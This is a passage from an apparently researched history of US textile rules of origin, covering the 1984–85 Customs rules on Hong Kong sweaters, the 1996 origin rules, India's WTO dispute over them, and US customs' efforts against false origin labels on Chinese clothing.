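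Retailers order clothes months ahead, and many had already signed contracts for garments that would now need another country's quota. On 23 August Customs announced an exemption for goods contracted for before 3 August and shipped to the United States by 31 October. Sweaters ordered in July still counted as Hong Kong's if they shipped in October, but if they shipped in November they counted as China's and the importer had to find Chinese quota for them. Gill notes that the exemption saved the Christmas season but did not help winter and spring orders. Some importers could find no quota in the new country of origin, and others found it only at prohibitive prices.

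Estimates of the trade at risk varied with what they covered. The importers who sued said the effect could reach $1.6 billion or more at retail prices. They also cited a Hong Kong government estimate that the rule would affect $700 million to $800 million of Hong Kong's yearly clothing trade with the United States. *Industry and Trade*, a chapter on 1984 in the Hong Kong government's yearbook, put the threatened share at one-seventh of all Hong Kong's exports to the United States under the Arrangement. Pakistan, speaking for developing countries that exported textiles, gave a figure of more than $3 billion for all of them. All these figures came from opponents of the rule, and the trade at risk is likely to be more than the trade actually lost.

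### The importers' lawsuit

Mast Industries, an American importer, sued on 9 August 1984, six days after Customs published the rule. The clothing company Laura Ashley and a coalition of retailers filed similar suits, and the Court of International Trade decided the three cases together. A coalition of American textile manufacturers and labour unions joined on the government's side.

The importers argued that the president had exceeded the powers Congress gave him and that the rule contradicted *Cardinal Glove*. They also objected that Customs had skipped the public notice and comment that American law normally requires for a new regulation. Judge DiCarlo ruled against them in *Mast Industries, Inc. v. Regan* in October 1984. A 1956 law let the president negotiate limits on textile imports and issue regulations to carry them out. DiCarlo held that this power covered the new definition of origin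 and that nothing in *Cardinal Glove* stopped the president from using it. He agreed that Customs had skipped notice and comment, but found that rules defining or altering the limits in trade agreements fell under an exemption for foreign affairs.

The importers also argued that the rule broke the Arrangement and the agreement with Hong Kong. DiCarlo did not decide whether it had, since he saw nothing in those agreements that gave private firms rights they could enforce in court. He also declined to examine the evidence of circumvention, because under earlier decisions a court could not review the president's findings of fact once it was clear that he had the authority to act. The importers therefore lost without any ruling on whether the loophole existed or how large it was.

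### Hong Kong's complaint

A government could raise the treaty question that private importers could not. Hong Kong was still a British colony, so the United Kingdom spoke for it on 2 October 1984 at the Council of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). GATT's *Minutes of Meeting* (1984) summarise the debate. The British delegate said that no country had a recognised right to impose its own origin rules on trading partners against their will, and that cancelled contracts had already cost Hong Kong many millions of dollars. Pakistan's delegate complained that the United States had not used the procedure for circumvention in Article 8 of the Arrangement. The European Community's delegate shared the aim of preventing fraud but called the American rule out of all proportion to that aim. The American delegate answered that Washington was the appropriate place to discuss these issues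 and that textile imports were still rising.

The rule also drew legal criticism from outside government. Janover (1984) argued in *New "Country of Origin" Textile Regulations Violate the Multifiber Arrangement* that it broke both the letter and the spirit of the agreements.

After American customs officers stopped some shipments of its woollen sweaters, Hong Kong complained to the Textiles Surveillance Body, the panel that supervised the Arrangement. According to *Textile Body Rules Against U.S. Rules of Origin* (Raghavan, 1984), a news report based on GATT sources, the panel noted in a unanimous decision on 14 December 1984 that the United States had not consulted Hong Kong before introducing the rule. It found that the change had upset "the balance of rights and obligations" in the agreement between them. It recommended that the two governments consult to restore that balance, and asked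 for a report before February 1985.

Hong Kong could lose the use of its quota without anyone reducing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hong Kong may ship 100 sweaters a year to the United States and China 10. Hong Kong knits 20 of its sweaters at home and joins the other 80 from Chinese panels, while China fills its quota with sweaters it makes entirely itself. The United States imports 110 sweaters. When the rule changes, the 80 sweaters count as Chinese, but China has no quota left for them. Imports fall to 30, although the two quotas still add up to 110, and Hong Kong can use its full quota again only if it knits another 80 sweaters at home.

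Raghavan reported that observers saw the decision as a precedent against using origin rules to restrict imports. He also reported the panel's view that an importing country must compensate an exporter whose rights such a rule affects. But the panel could only make recommendations, and Customs had not yet written the final rule.

### The final rule of March 1985

Customs received more than 650 comments on the interim rule. It published the final version in March 1985, on the 5th according to Carman and on the 1st according to Gill, and the rule took effect on 4 April. Customs added two lists to show what usually would and would not count as a substantial transformation.

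Spinning yarn, weaving or knitting cloth, and cutting cloth and then assembling the pieces usually conferred origin. So did the "substantial assembly" of a garment, such as a suit or shirt, by sewing together all its pieces after they were cut in another country. That phrase left room for argument about simpler garments until a new assembly rule replaced it in 1996. Labelling, pressing, packing, dyeing alone, and joining knit-to-shape parts from a single country usually did not confer origin. Washing, drying or mending a sweater as well as joining its panels did not change this.

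Two garments show how the rules differed. One Hong Kong factory makes a sweater by joining panels knitted to shape in China. Another sews a shirt from cloth woven and cut in China.

| Rule | Sweater panels knitted in China, joined in Hong Kong | Shirt cloth woven and cut in China, sewn in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 September 1984 | Hong Kong: the panels became a sweater there | Hong Kong: the pieces became a shirt there |
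| Interim rule, from 7 September 1984 | China: joining finished parts did not count | China: joining finished parts did not count |
| Final rule, from 4 April 1985 | China: joining knit-to-shape panels did not count | Hong Kong: sewing all the cut pieces of a shirt counted |

Treating the two differently makes some practical sense. Knitters make sweater panels in their final shape, so only joining and finishing remain, whereas sewing and tailoring a shirt takes many separate operations. The distinction also matched the trade that American sweater makers had complained about.

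A firm that had adapted to the interim rule by spending the winter finding Chinese quota for its shirts now needed Hong Kong quota instead. Gill reports that importers were again locked into contracts for goods they could not bring in. By then many suppliers and importers preferred the interim rule, because they often benefited from having clothes counted against the country that made the pieces.

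Gill writes that the final rule put importers in almost exactly the position they had been in before August 1984. But the Executive Council of Hong Kong (1985), which advised the colony's governor, was told that the rule had "failed to meet Hong Kong's position on knitwear" and that there was little hope of changing it. Pakistan's delegate, speaking for exporters generally, complained that the rule had come into force with few changes despite the panel's decision, according to SUNS (1985), a news service covering trade talks in Geneva. Gill's description is closer to the text of the rule for most clothes, but Hong Kong had gone to the panel about sweaters, and the final rule gave it no relief on those.

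The knitwear firms had to move the knitting to Hong Kong or lose much of their American business. According to the yearbook's next *Industry and Trade* chapter, they were still adjusting at the end of 1985 because they needed to invest in new knitting machines and train workers.

### Where knitting to shape ends

The final rule still gave manufacturers a reason to split the work. If a firm knitted plain cloth in one country and cut and sewed it in another, the second country became the origin, but if it knitted finished panels in the first country, the first country was the origin. Importers therefore asked Customs about methods that fell between the two.

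*Country of origin of certain sweaters* (1989), a ruling letter from U.S. Customs and Border Protection, concerns an importer that planned to have cloth knitted in long continuous pieces in South Korea, Taiwan or China. Pulling out certain threads would separate each piece into panels, which workers in a second country would make into sweaters. Customs treated the panels as already dedicated to use in sweaters and ruled that the sweaters came from whichever country had knitted the panels. According to the letter, Customs had already ruled several times on virtually identical plans.

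Levi Strauss tried a variation in 1991. Its supplier knitted cloth in Hong Kong with lines marking where one sweater front ended and the next began, and workers on Saipan, an American territory in the Pacific, cut along the lines and joined the parts. In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin of Sweaters* (1991), officials held that the marked cloth qualified as knit-to-shape parts, so the sweaters counted against Hong Kong's quota.

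By then Customs had also adopted the quota test for duties and labels. Another letter, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of origin of sweaters* (1991), dealt with the original arrangement, in which Chinese panels were linked in Hong Kong. The importer needed a Chinese visa but could label the sweaters "Knit in China, Assembled in Hong Kong".

Mast Industries went back to court over cotton fabric that a Chinese mill had woven and a Hong Kong firm had finished. When Mast tried to import the fabric in July 1986, Customs refused entry because the shipment had a Hong Kong visa instead of a Chinese one, which Mast could not get. The company offered evidence that such finishing could raise the value of the cloth by 20 to 30 percent. But the final rule usually required both dyeing and printing, plus at least two other finishing processes such as bleaching or shrinking. The Hong Kong firm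 had not done all of these, and Carman ruled for Customs in January 1987. An appeals court upheld him in June, calling the old case law "the source of evil that the regulation was meant to correct".

That same month the trade court reached a different result for steel, which had quotas but no special origin rule. In *Ferrostaal*, a case Gill discusses, one country made the steel and a second processed it, and only the first had a limit on its exports to the United States. The government wanted the steel counted against that limit, but the court applied the ordinary test and found that the steel came from the second country. Without the textile regulation, Mast might have had a better chance.

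### Closing a loophole by rule or by treaty

The American government argued that *Cardinal Glove* had "severely jeopardized" the textile agreements. A country that had filled its quota could nearly finish its goods, send them to another country for a little sewing or packing, and ship them to the United States under the second country's quota. The chairman of the textile committee told the court that imports had grown by 25 percent in 1983 and by 41 percent in the first half of 1984, growth the government blamed on circumvention.

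American producers mostly agreed. W. Ray Shockley, a lobbyist for the textile mills, welcomed the rule in testimony printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *State of the U.S. Textile Industry* (1985), but thought stronger measures were necessary. He spoke for a coalition that included the American Apparel Manufacturers Association. Two weeks earlier, however, Hudgins had reported that the association opposed the new restrictions, probably because American manufacturers used imports themselves.

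A large trade depended on the loophole, as the Chinese share of Hong Kong's knitwear shows, but the import figures are weak evidence of the loophole's size. According to a statement that the United States sent to other governments, published as GATT's *Trade in Textiles* (1984), imports from the European Community more than doubled between 1982 and the year to September 1984. The Community had no American quotas to evade, so much of the growth must have had other causes.

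The argument also works better for gloves sewn in Haiti than for sweaters joined in Hong Kong. Sending parts to a country that faced no quota, or had plenty to spare, could add to total imports. But every sweater joined in Hong Kong used up a unit of a quota that the United States had negotiated. If Hong Kong would have filled that quota anyway, Chinese panels made its sweaters cheaper without increasing their number. The panels raised American imports only if Hong Kong's own knitters could not have filled the quota at a price American stores would pay. That may well have been the case, since four-fifths of Hong Kong's knitwear depended on Chinese panels.

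Gill accepts that the agreements with China and Hong Kong contained a loophole. He thinks the government should have closed it by amending those agreements, which he calls a relatively simple matter, and left the origin rule alone. Importers need a neutral rule because they arrange production around it years in advance. If officials change it whenever it gets in the way of short-term trade policy, importers cannot know which quota their goods will need. The interim rule also disrupted a textile import trade worth about $15 billion a year to deal with sweaters from one place.

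His remedy would have been harder to carry out than he suggests. An amendment needed the consent of Hong Kong or China, and neither had an obvious reason to give up the trade without getting something in return. China had already retaliated during a textile dispute in 1983, when it stopped buying American wheat for several months. Amending two agreements would also have left out goods finished in Haiti or anywhere else, whereas a customs rule covered every exporter.

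Gill's complaint about procedure is more persuasive. Customs asked for comments only when it published the interim rule, and after reading them it abandoned most of the change within seven months. If it had asked before the rule took effect, it might well have adopted the narrower version without making importers of shirts and other sewn clothes switch quotas twice.

Gill reports that by 1987 the governments had amended the agreements with both China and Hong Kong to compensate for the new origin rule, though he does not give the amounts. He cites this as evidence that negotiation could have solved the problem from the start. But Hong Kong negotiated these changes with the rule already in force, and it might not have accepted the same terms in 1984.

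## Garments cut in Hong Kong and sewn in China, and the rule of 1996

The American rule of 1985 settled the origin of Hong Kong's sweaters but left a loophole for clothes sewn from cloth. Customs usually assigned a shirt or suit to the country where it was sewn. For simpler clothes, it often judged the sewing too minor to count and assigned them to the country where the cloth was cut. A Hong Kong firm could therefore cut the cloth for plain trousers in Hong Kong, have it sewn in China, and ship the trousers to the United States on Hong Kong's quota. Because cutting needs few workers and sewing needs many, the firm kept most of the saving from Chinese wages.

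The U.S. Customs Service's *Rules of Origin for Textile and Apparel Products* (May 1995) defended this practice even as it proposed a regulation to end it. Critics had argued since 1984 that cutting was far too minor to decide origin. Customs replied that it had never based origin on the time or expense involved. A roll of cloth can become many things, but a piece cut as a trouser leg can only become part of a pair of trousers.

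### What Congress changed

Congress overturned the practice in section 334 of the Uruguay Round Agreements Act, which brought the new World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements into American law. President Clinton signed the act on 8 December 1994. Section 334, now in the U.S. Code as *Rules of origin for textile and apparel products*, sets out principles and leaves the details to the Treasury. American officials later called the rules Breaux-Cardin, after their sponsors in Congress.

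The U.S. Customs Service published the final regulation, *Rules of Origin for Textile and Apparel Products* (1995), in September 1995. It applied to goods entering the country from 1 July 1996. The administration had told Congress that the change was meant to reflect where the most significant production took place, combat transshipment and other ways around the quotas, and bring American rules closer to those of other large importers.

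| Goods | Step that decided origin before July 1996 | Step that decided origin from July 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sewn garment, such as plain trousers | Often cutting the cloth | Sewing the pieces together |
| Shirt or suit | Usually sewing the pieces together | Sewing the pieces together |
| Sweater made of panels knitted to shape | Knitting the panels | Knitting the panels |
| Cloth | Weaving or knitting, or dyeing and printing with at least two other finishing processes | Weaving or knitting |
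| Scarves, bed linen and similar flat goods | Often later work on the cloth | Weaving or knitting the cloth |

Customs inferred from Section 334 that cutting no longer conferred origin, though the section did not state this. Congress had named assembly three times as a step that confers origin and had not mentioned cutting. It had also written a special provision that let importers keep excluding from dutiable value the pieces that American firms cut from foreign cloth and sent abroad for sewing. Customs pointed out that this provision would have been unnecessary if cutting still made the pieces American.

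Customs officers were to work through five tests and stop at the first that gave an answer:

1. If one country did all the work, the goods came from there.
2. If not, officers looked up the goods in a long table showing what change a single country had to make to all the foreign materials.
3. If that failed, they asked which country had knitted the goods to shape or, for most other goods, had wholly assembled them.
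4. The next test chose the country of the most important assembly or manufacturing process.
5. The last chose the final country in which an important process took place.

Customs declined to define "important". It ruled out comparing wages or the price of machinery, so sewing in a low-wage country counted as much as the same sewing in Hong Kong. It settled only one comparison in advance, that making cloth is more important than cutting it.

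The definition of "knit to shape" also changed. Previously, if one major part of a garment was knitted to shape, Customs did not use the place of assembly to decide the garment's origin. Under the new definition, such parts had to make up at least half of the outer surface. A pullover with a front knitted to shape in China, and a back and sleeves cut from ordinary cloth, had been Chinese wherever it was sewn. From July 1996 its origin was the country where it was sewn.

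### One pair of trousers under both rules

Suppose a mill in Pakistan weaves cotton cloth and a Hong Kong firm cuts it into pieces for trousers with an elastic waist. Workers in southern China sew the pieces together, and the trousers return to Hong Kong for pressing and packing.

Under the old rule, cutting Pakistani cloth into trouser pieces in Hong Kong made the pieces products of Hong Kong. The trousers kept that origin after being sewn in China if US Customs judged the sewing too simple to change it, since pressing and packing never did. A shipment of 1,000 dozen pairs then used 1,000 dozen of Hong Kong's quota for cotton trousers. From July 1996, origin depended on where the trousers were sewn, so the same shipment needed a Chinese export visa and used 1,000 dozen of China's quota. In the early 1980s, the US limit on cotton trousers from Hong Kong had been more than three times the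 limit on those from China.

The firm could bring the sewing back to Hong Kong and keep using its own quota, or move it to a third country with unused quota. It could even have the cloth cut in China, since the place of cutting no longer determined a garment's origin.

Importers had almost nineteen months between Clinton's signature and the first day of the new rules, whereas Customs had given them five weeks in 1984. Goods under contracts signed before 20 July 1994 could enter under the old rules until the start of 1998, if the importer had filed the contract with Customs soon after the Act became law. Some importers wanted a grace period for ships that arrived late with visas from the wrong country. Customs answered that the law did not allow one and referred them to the Committee for the Implementation of Textile Agreements.

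Congress left Israel under the old practice unless both governments agreed to change it.

### Hong Kong asks which work is minor

The new regulation still let a firm send a little sewing abroad. Workers in China could make up collars, cuffs and pockets, or add buttons and embroidery, without affecting the origin of a garment assembled in Hong Kong. Customs called this work minor, and a Hong Kong firm that wanted to use as much Chinese labour as possible needed to know which operations qualified.

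During the 1995 comment period, someone asked Customs to list the permitted subassemblies, as the Hong Kong government had done in its own rules. Customs refused, saying it could not foresee all the factors that might matter, and offered advance rulings on individual garments instead. It had little sympathy for uncertain importers, writing that a large proportion of work divided among countries was unnecessary for manufacturing and was "done more for quota-engineering purposes".

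Customs conceded that joining all the components of a garment was always at least as important as making one of its subassemblies. So even if a subassembly was too large to count as minor, the last of the five tests would still favour the country that joined the components. That should have reassured firms that did the final sewing in Hong Kong.

In consultations with the United States in the first half of 1996, Hong Kong's officials complained that traders could not plan ahead without details for each type of garment. The Hong Kong Textile Council had already sent US Customs 13 requests for rulings and was still waiting for answers. The American negotiators could not give binding rulings, but they explained more of the rules and promised to ask Customs to reply as soon as possible.

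The traders' complaint was reasonable, but a list of minor processes would have created a problem for the Americans by showing firms exactly how much sewing they could move to China. The lawyer Joseph LaNasa argues that the more precise an origin rule becomes, the easier it is for companies to obey its wording while defeating its purpose (paper reprinted in Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2016, *International and Regional Trade Law*, a collection of course materials).

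Hong Kong's knitwear firms were in a better position, because the origin of their goods still depended on an early step, knitting the panels. Hong Kong's *Legislative Council Brief* (2004) describes a government licensing scheme, begun in August 1991, that let a firm knit panels in Hong Kong, export them under a special licence, and bring the finished or partly finished garments back under another. The United States treated these sweaters as made in Hong Kong. Hong Kong's own law treated the place where workers joined the panels as the place of manufacture, so the government needed a special notice to label sweaters bound for the United States by where they had been knitted. The government dropped the scheme when the quotas ended in 2005, and from then on either knitting or joining the panels in Hong Kong was enough for a sweater to count as made there.

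### Silk scarves and bed linen

Hong Kong also made bed linen and similar goods from imported cloth and shipped them on its own quota. Section 334 ended this, because a bed sheet now counted as a product of the country where its cloth was woven, wherever it was cut and hemmed. Hong Kong's officials raised the problem in the same consultations, and the American side agreed to consider the effect.

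The same provision hit European firms that made printed scarves from plain Chinese silk. Under the 1985 rule, dyeing, printing and other finishing could make the cloth European. From July 1996 the United States treated the scarves as Chinese because the silk was woven in China. They had to be labelled as Chinese, which was a serious problem because they sold partly on being European, and they lost the quota-free treatment that European textiles received.

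The European Community complained at the WTO in 1997 and again in 1998. The two sides settled, and Congress amended the law in section 405 of the Trade and Development Act of 2000. The *First Written Submission of the United States* (2002), from the Office of the United States Trade Representative, presents the amendment as the settlement of the European case. The Europeans had persuaded the Americans that, for these goods, dyeing and printing were a better guide to the most important step in production.

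Section 405 brought back much of the old finishing test for cloth of silk, cotton, man-made fibre or vegetable fibre, so dyeing, printing and two further processes could again decide its origin. It also applied the test to goods under seven tariff headings, including silk scarves, but not to those made of cotton, wool or certain cotton blends. CBP's *Rules of Origin for Textile and Apparel Products* (2003) made the changes final.

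The results could be odd. If a Portuguese firm dyed, printed, bleached and shrank cotton cloth woven in Pakistan, a roll of that cloth counted as Portuguese, but a bed sheet the firm cut and hemmed from it counted as Pakistani.

### India's case at the WTO

India exported bed linen, quilts, table linen and wall hangings, and the amendment did little for cotton goods. India requested consultations with the United States on 11 January 2002 and, when these failed, asked for a panel to judge the dispute, known as DS243. The three panellists, chaired by Lars Anell, met the two governments in December 2002 and January 2003. China, the European Communities and the Philippines also argued before the panel, according to its report, the WTO's *United States – Rules of Origin for Textiles and Apparel Products* (2003).

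India relied on the WTO's Agreement on Rules of Origin, which governments had negotiated partly because of disputes over the Multi-Fibre Arrangement. The agreement called for common rules of origin worldwide. Until those were ready, Article 2(b) forbade governments to use origin rules "as instruments to pursue trade objectives". India argued that Congress had used them this way to protect American textile makers. It gave the example of a $200 down comforter, cut, sewn and filled in one country from a few dollars' worth of plain cloth woven in another. Under the new American rule, the comforter counted as a product of the country that wove the cloth. India said the rule had moved a range of goods from generous quotas, or no quotas, to the strict quotas set for developing countries.

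India also objected to the amendment of 2000. According to the WTO (2003), India argued that the changes had made the rules extraordinarily complex, with different tests for similar products, and that section 405 served European export interests.

The United States accepted that a government could not use origin rules to protect its industry, but denied doing so. It also agreed with the Europeans, in USTR's *Responses of the United States to the Panel's Questions for the Parties* (2003), that governments did not have to base their rules on substantial transformation until the common rules were ready.

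The panel looked first at the design of the rule, in the passages that Weiler and colleagues reprint. India had argued that cloth has many uses until someone cuts and sews it into a pillowcase. The panel found nothing in Article 2 on which production step was the most important, so governments could largely decide this. It did not think it unreasonable to regard a bed sheet as basically cloth. Many governments in the talks on common rules supported the same test for flat goods.

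The panel then considered the rule's effect on trade. India had not shown which countries had American quotas for these goods, how large the quotas were, how fully exporters used them, or who supplied the cloth. The panel thought either side could have found this information without much difficulty, some of it in notices governments had already sent to the WTO. Without it, the panel could not tell whether the rule had brought more imports under quota.

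India had also cited congressional reports, statements by two senators, and articles by academics and a trade lawyer as evidence of what Congress intended. The panel gave these little weight because it had to judge the law's purpose from the law itself. It concluded that India had failed to prove its case under Article 2(b) and rejected the other claims, including the claim that section 405 discriminated in favour of Europe. WTO members adopted the report on 23 July 2003.

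### How far an origin rule may serve a quota

The panel also said that figures proving tighter quotas, which India had not supplied, would not have been enough. Governments may use origin rules to implement and support a quota, but not to add to the protection it already gives.

Suppose a government sets a quota of 100 crates of sheets for one exporter. Under a loose origin rule, the exporter's mills also send cloth to a neighbour without a quota, which hems it into another 50 crates. The government then changes the rule so that all sheets count against the country that wove the cloth, and imports fall from 150 crates to 100. Trade is more restricted, but only to the level the government set. If the change instead made part of the quota unusable, so that only 70 crates arrived, the rule itself would be keeping out sheets that the quota allowed. The panel gave a similar example of extra protection,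 a rule that discourages exporters from using their full quota. In its view, India had shown at most the direction in which trade changed, not the level it reached.

A government can therefore choose the production step that puts goods under the tighter quota, as long as it can defend the choice as a reasonable view of how the goods are made. A complaining country has to find evidence of protection in the design of the rule, and needs detailed trade figures to prove any effect. The ban on extra protection still matters, but it is hard to enforce.

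American officials welcomed the result. *The Administration's Efforts on Textile Issues* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2003) told the domestic industry that the government had defended its right to limit textile imports. The WTO agreement allowed the quotas themselves, and the panel objected only to protection beyond them, so this statement differs from what India had alleged, although it sounds similar.

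Raghavan's *Rules of Origin panel ruling damages MFN principle* argued that the ruling would harm the WTO's basic principle that a country should treat its trading partners alike. He had some reason to worry, since Congress had relaxed the weaving test for European silk scarves but kept it for cotton bed linen. In Pakistan, Dawn's *WTO condones US rules of origin for textile* predicted that exporters would face a complete lack of transparency. That was an exaggeration, because the regulation had a published test for each product, though Hong Kong's 13 requests show that Customs still had a lot of discretion over minor work.

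Article 2 was supposed to be temporary. Governments had meant to finish the common rules by July 1998, but Weiler and colleagues still described them as incomplete in 2016.

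## False labels of origin on Chinese clothing, and how inspectors looked for them

Some exporters turned to transshipment, naming the wrong country of origin instead of trying to meet the American origin rules. In late 2003 Janet Labuda, who ran textile enforcement at US customs, estimated that about 90 percent of illegal transshipments came from China, according to California Apparel News' *Customs Enforcement Set to Heat Up in '04*.

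According to GAO's *International Trade* (2004), an audit by the investigative agency of the US Congress, exporters cheated when their country's quota ran out or when a share of it cost too much to buy. By 1 November 2003, for example, China, India and Indonesia had used about 80 percent or more of their American quotas for knit shirts and blouses, so their exporters had reason to fear that the quotas would run out before the end of the year.

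### Labels, papers and invented factories

To pass off a Chinese shirt as Thai, an exporter needed a Thai label, a set of papers, and the name of a factory that could plausibly have made the shirt.

A Los Angeles customs broker told California Apparel News that several large Thai companies had replaced "Made in China" labels with "Made in Thailand" ones and got caught. Changing a label was easier than getting the export visa that many shipments also needed, and some exporters forged the visa. In the second half of 2003, customs officers in the Los Angeles area found $52.4 million worth of textiles and clothing with counterfeit documents, including $14.5 million in the name of Vietnam, $13 million in the name of Russia and $10 million in the name of the Maldives.

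Some forgers used the name of a real factory. When American officers called a South African manufacturer named on the papers for a shipment of woven clothes, he told them that he made only knitwear. Other forgers made up a factory. In 1994 a customs team travelled to Fiji to inspect a clothing supplier and found that it did not exist, according to Business Standard's *US Reduces China's Textile Import Quotas* (1996). Goods with forged papers did not have to pass through the country on the label.

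Customs officers could rarely detect a false origin from the clothes alone. They sometimes noticed that a label had been replaced, but a T-shirt with a false origin usually looks like any other. Drugs found in a container are themselves evidence of a crime, but with clothing, officers had to work out from factory records where it was sewn.

### Cutting China's quota

The United States could punish either the country that made the goods or the country falsely named as their origin. In 1992 it cut Taiwan's quota by about 4 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Cutting Taiwan's Textile Quota* (1992) reported that the United States took 62 million square yards off a quota of 1.6 billion because companies in Taiwan had re-exported Chinese and Vietnamese textiles.

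China promised in January 1993 to prosecute firms that mislabelled textiles. China and the United States then negotiated over penalties for nine months and failed to agree. Sixteen other trading partners had already accepted clauses that let the United States penalise them for transshipment, but China would not. In the first week of January 1994 Mickey Kantor, the US Trade Representative, announced that the United States would cut China's textile quotas by 25 to 35 percent from 17 January, reducing Chinese shipments by $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion. China threatened to retaliate.

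Counsell (1994), in *US slashes Chinese textile quota by 25-35%*, reported that China had sold the United States about $4.5 billion of textiles and clothing in 1993, and that smuggling and illegal transshipment added an estimated $2 billion. Counsell did not say who made the estimate. The Roanoke Times' *Last-Minute Deal Averts Trade War* (1994) attributed it to the American textile industry, which also claimed that the trade had cost 50,000 American jobs, while The Christian Science Monitor's *U.S. and China Agree to Talks* attributed it to the Clinton administration. Both had an interest in a high number, and none of these reports explains how anyone arrived at it. International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Under U.S. Pressure China Promises to Bring Criminal Action against Textile Fraudsters* had given the same $2 billion figure a year earlier (1993), when it put legal trade at nearly $4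 billion. The $2 billion is best read as a rough guess that officials and lobbyists repeated.

The cut never took effect. On 17 January, after three days of talks in Beijing, the two governments signed a three-year agreement that slowed the growth of China's quotas, added limits on silk clothing and gave the United States new powers against transshipment. The quotas stayed tight. The Committee for the Implementation of Textile Agreements' *Announcement of Import Restraint Limits* (1994) set China's limit for cotton trousers that year at 2,395,060 dozen pairs, only about a third more than in 1983. The president of the American Textile Manufacturers Institute welcomed the agreement but thought the government should also have cut the quotas, as a warning to China and to other offenders such as Pakistan.

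### Triple charges

One of the new powers was the triple charge. If American officials found that 1,000 dozen Chinese trousers had entered the country as Mongolian, they could already charge 1,000 dozen to China's quota, and the new clause let them charge 3,000 dozen. SUNS (1994) reported that Pakistan and India accepted similar clauses at about the same time.

American officials first used the triple charge against China in September 1996. Customs investigators had traced 2 million Chinese garments, worth $19 million, that importers had declared as products of seven other countries, including Italy, Turkey, Venezuela and Panama. Negotiators showed the evidence to Chinese officials, who did not rebut it. The Committee for the Implementation of Textile Agreements' *New Transshipment and Misclassification Charges* (1996) then set deductions from about a dozen of China's quotas. Some were for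 goods entered under the wrong product category, and five were triple charges for repeated violations. The deduction for cotton trousers was 57,059 dozen pairs, about 2.4 percent of China's limit for 1994.

A triple charge deters a country only if officials trace more than a third of the falsely labeled goods. Suppose exporters ship 100 dozen shirts under false labels and American officials trace 10 dozen of them. A triple charge takes 30 dozen off the country's quota instead of 10, but the country still sells 70 dozen more than its quota allows.

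They probably came nowhere near that. GAO reports that the United States charged $139 million to foreign quotas for transshipment from 1994 to 2001, all of it to China and Pakistan. If $2 billion a year was right, the charges recovered less than 1 percent of the illegal trade. Even if the true amount was a tenth of that, they recovered about 9 percent. Officials could make a charge only if they could prove which country had made the goods, which was harder than proving that the label was false.

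The charges also came out of the whole country's quota, so honest exporters could lose business because of other firms' actions. This gave the exporting government a reason to police its own factories, and an official of the textile committee told GAO that the committee intended this. Kantor had accused the Chinese government of knowingly letting state-run firms break the rules.

In February 1997 the two governments agreed on quotas for another four years. USTR's *U.S. and China Reach Four-Year Textile Trade Agreement* reports that the new agreement kept the triple charge and lowered the limits in fourteen categories where China had repeatedly broken the previous agreement. It also provided for an electronic visa system, which would make paper forgeries less useful.

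### From trade figures to the port

The 2004 audit gives the fullest description of how American customs looked for false labels. Each year, analysts at a customs office in New York started by searching trade and production figures for surges in quota goods from countries without quotas. They combined what they found with tips from companies and the results of earlier inspections to draw up a list of about 16 high-risk countries.

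Most of these were places that false labels named as the origin of the goods, such as Hong Kong and Macau, which had generous quotas, or Central American and African countries with trade preferences, where Asian firms were also opening real factories. A locked building in Macau, or a workshop without the right machines, was evidence that the clothes had come from somewhere else. A visit to a busy factory in China would prove little, because nobody doubted that China could make the clothes.

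Customs then sent teams to about 11 of the countries each year. Before each trip, analysts and port officers chose the most suspicious factories, about 45 per country on average. The team spent one or two weeks visiting them. Inspectors compared each factory's machines and workforce with the amount it had supposedly shipped. They also brought the entry papers for particular shipments and traced those shipments back through the factory's books, as the U.S. Department of Commerce explained to Congress in 2003.

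The findings went into customs' computer system for imports. When a shipment arrived from a listed factory, port officers held it, took a sample garment and asked the importer for production records. The importer had 30 days to prove the origin. If the records did not arrive in time or did not support the claimed origin, officers refused entry. They could also seize the goods, but only with evidence that someone had broken the law.

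In 2002 customs processed more than 3 million textile and clothing shipments and selected 2,482 of them, about 0.08 percent, for review. The audit's summary incorrectly gives the share as less than 0.01 percent. Officers reviewed about three-quarters of the selected shipments. They refused entry to 455, worth $20 million, imposed 45 penalties and seized 24 shipments. Textile and clothing imports that year totaled about $81 billion.

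Customs also had a slower remedy through the textile committee, which could ask a foreign government to investigate a suspect factory. If the committee got no satisfactory answer within 30 days, it could bar the factory's goods from the United States, usually for two years. Most governments investigated. Hong Kong did the most, and its courts convicted 500 offenders for false origin claims between 1997 and October 2003.

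### What the visits found

The Commerce Department's figures cover 1,499 factories that teams visited between 2000 and the middle of 2003.

| Result of the visit | Factories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence of transshipment | 410 | 27% |
| Low risk | 370 | 25% |
| High risk | 261 | 17% |
| Evidence of transshipment | 35 | 2% |
| Permanently closed | 286 | 19% |
| Temporarily closed | 24 | 2% |
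| Refused to admit the team | 113 | 8% |

The department reported problems at 73 percent of the factories, but it counted every factory outside the table's first row, including those its own inspectors considered low risk. GAO counted only high-risk factories, permanent closures, refusals and actual evidence, and concluded that about half had serious problems. By that definition, the share in the table is 46 percent.

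Results were worse in Hong Kong in November 2003, when a team visited 207 factories. More than half were closed or refused to let the officers in. Six showed evidence of transshipment, 23 showed a high potential for it, and 40 showed little or no sign of it.

Clothing workshops often go out of business, so a closed factory was not proof of fraud. It became suspicious when goods kept arriving in its name, which the Commerce Department says happened regularly. The department credited inspections in Hong Kong with identifying 282 closed factories between May 2001 and May 2003 and keeping out $518 million of goods. That sum is hard to reconcile with the audit, which puts the total value of textiles that ports refused in 2001 and 2002 at about $42 million. The $518 million may include goods the factories had shipped earlier, or goods that importers never tried to bring in.

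Some visits produced results quickly. After imports of bed linen from Thailand surged, a team found that three of the country's five largest exporters to the United States were transshipping, and the Thai government revoked their export rights.

Vietnam was a harder case. The United States gave it normal tariffs in December 2001 and had no quota on its clothing until July 2003. Monthly US imports of Vietnamese textiles and clothing rose from an average of $4 million in 2000 and 2001 to $349 million in July 2003. American negotiators based the new quota on existing imports, much as the base-period rule had required, so Chinese shirts with Vietnamese labels could have raised Vietnam's quota for years.

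By April 2003, as negotiators were finishing the agreement, customs officials seriously doubted the import figures. The final text let the United States reduce the quota by the amount of any transshipped goods it later found. In August three teams spent three weeks visiting 102 Vietnamese factories. Six were closed or refused entry, forgers had used the names of 13 others, and the inspectors considered 18 to be high risk. Real growth explained some of the surge, but customs found evidence of fraud only many months after it began.

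### What the auditors criticised

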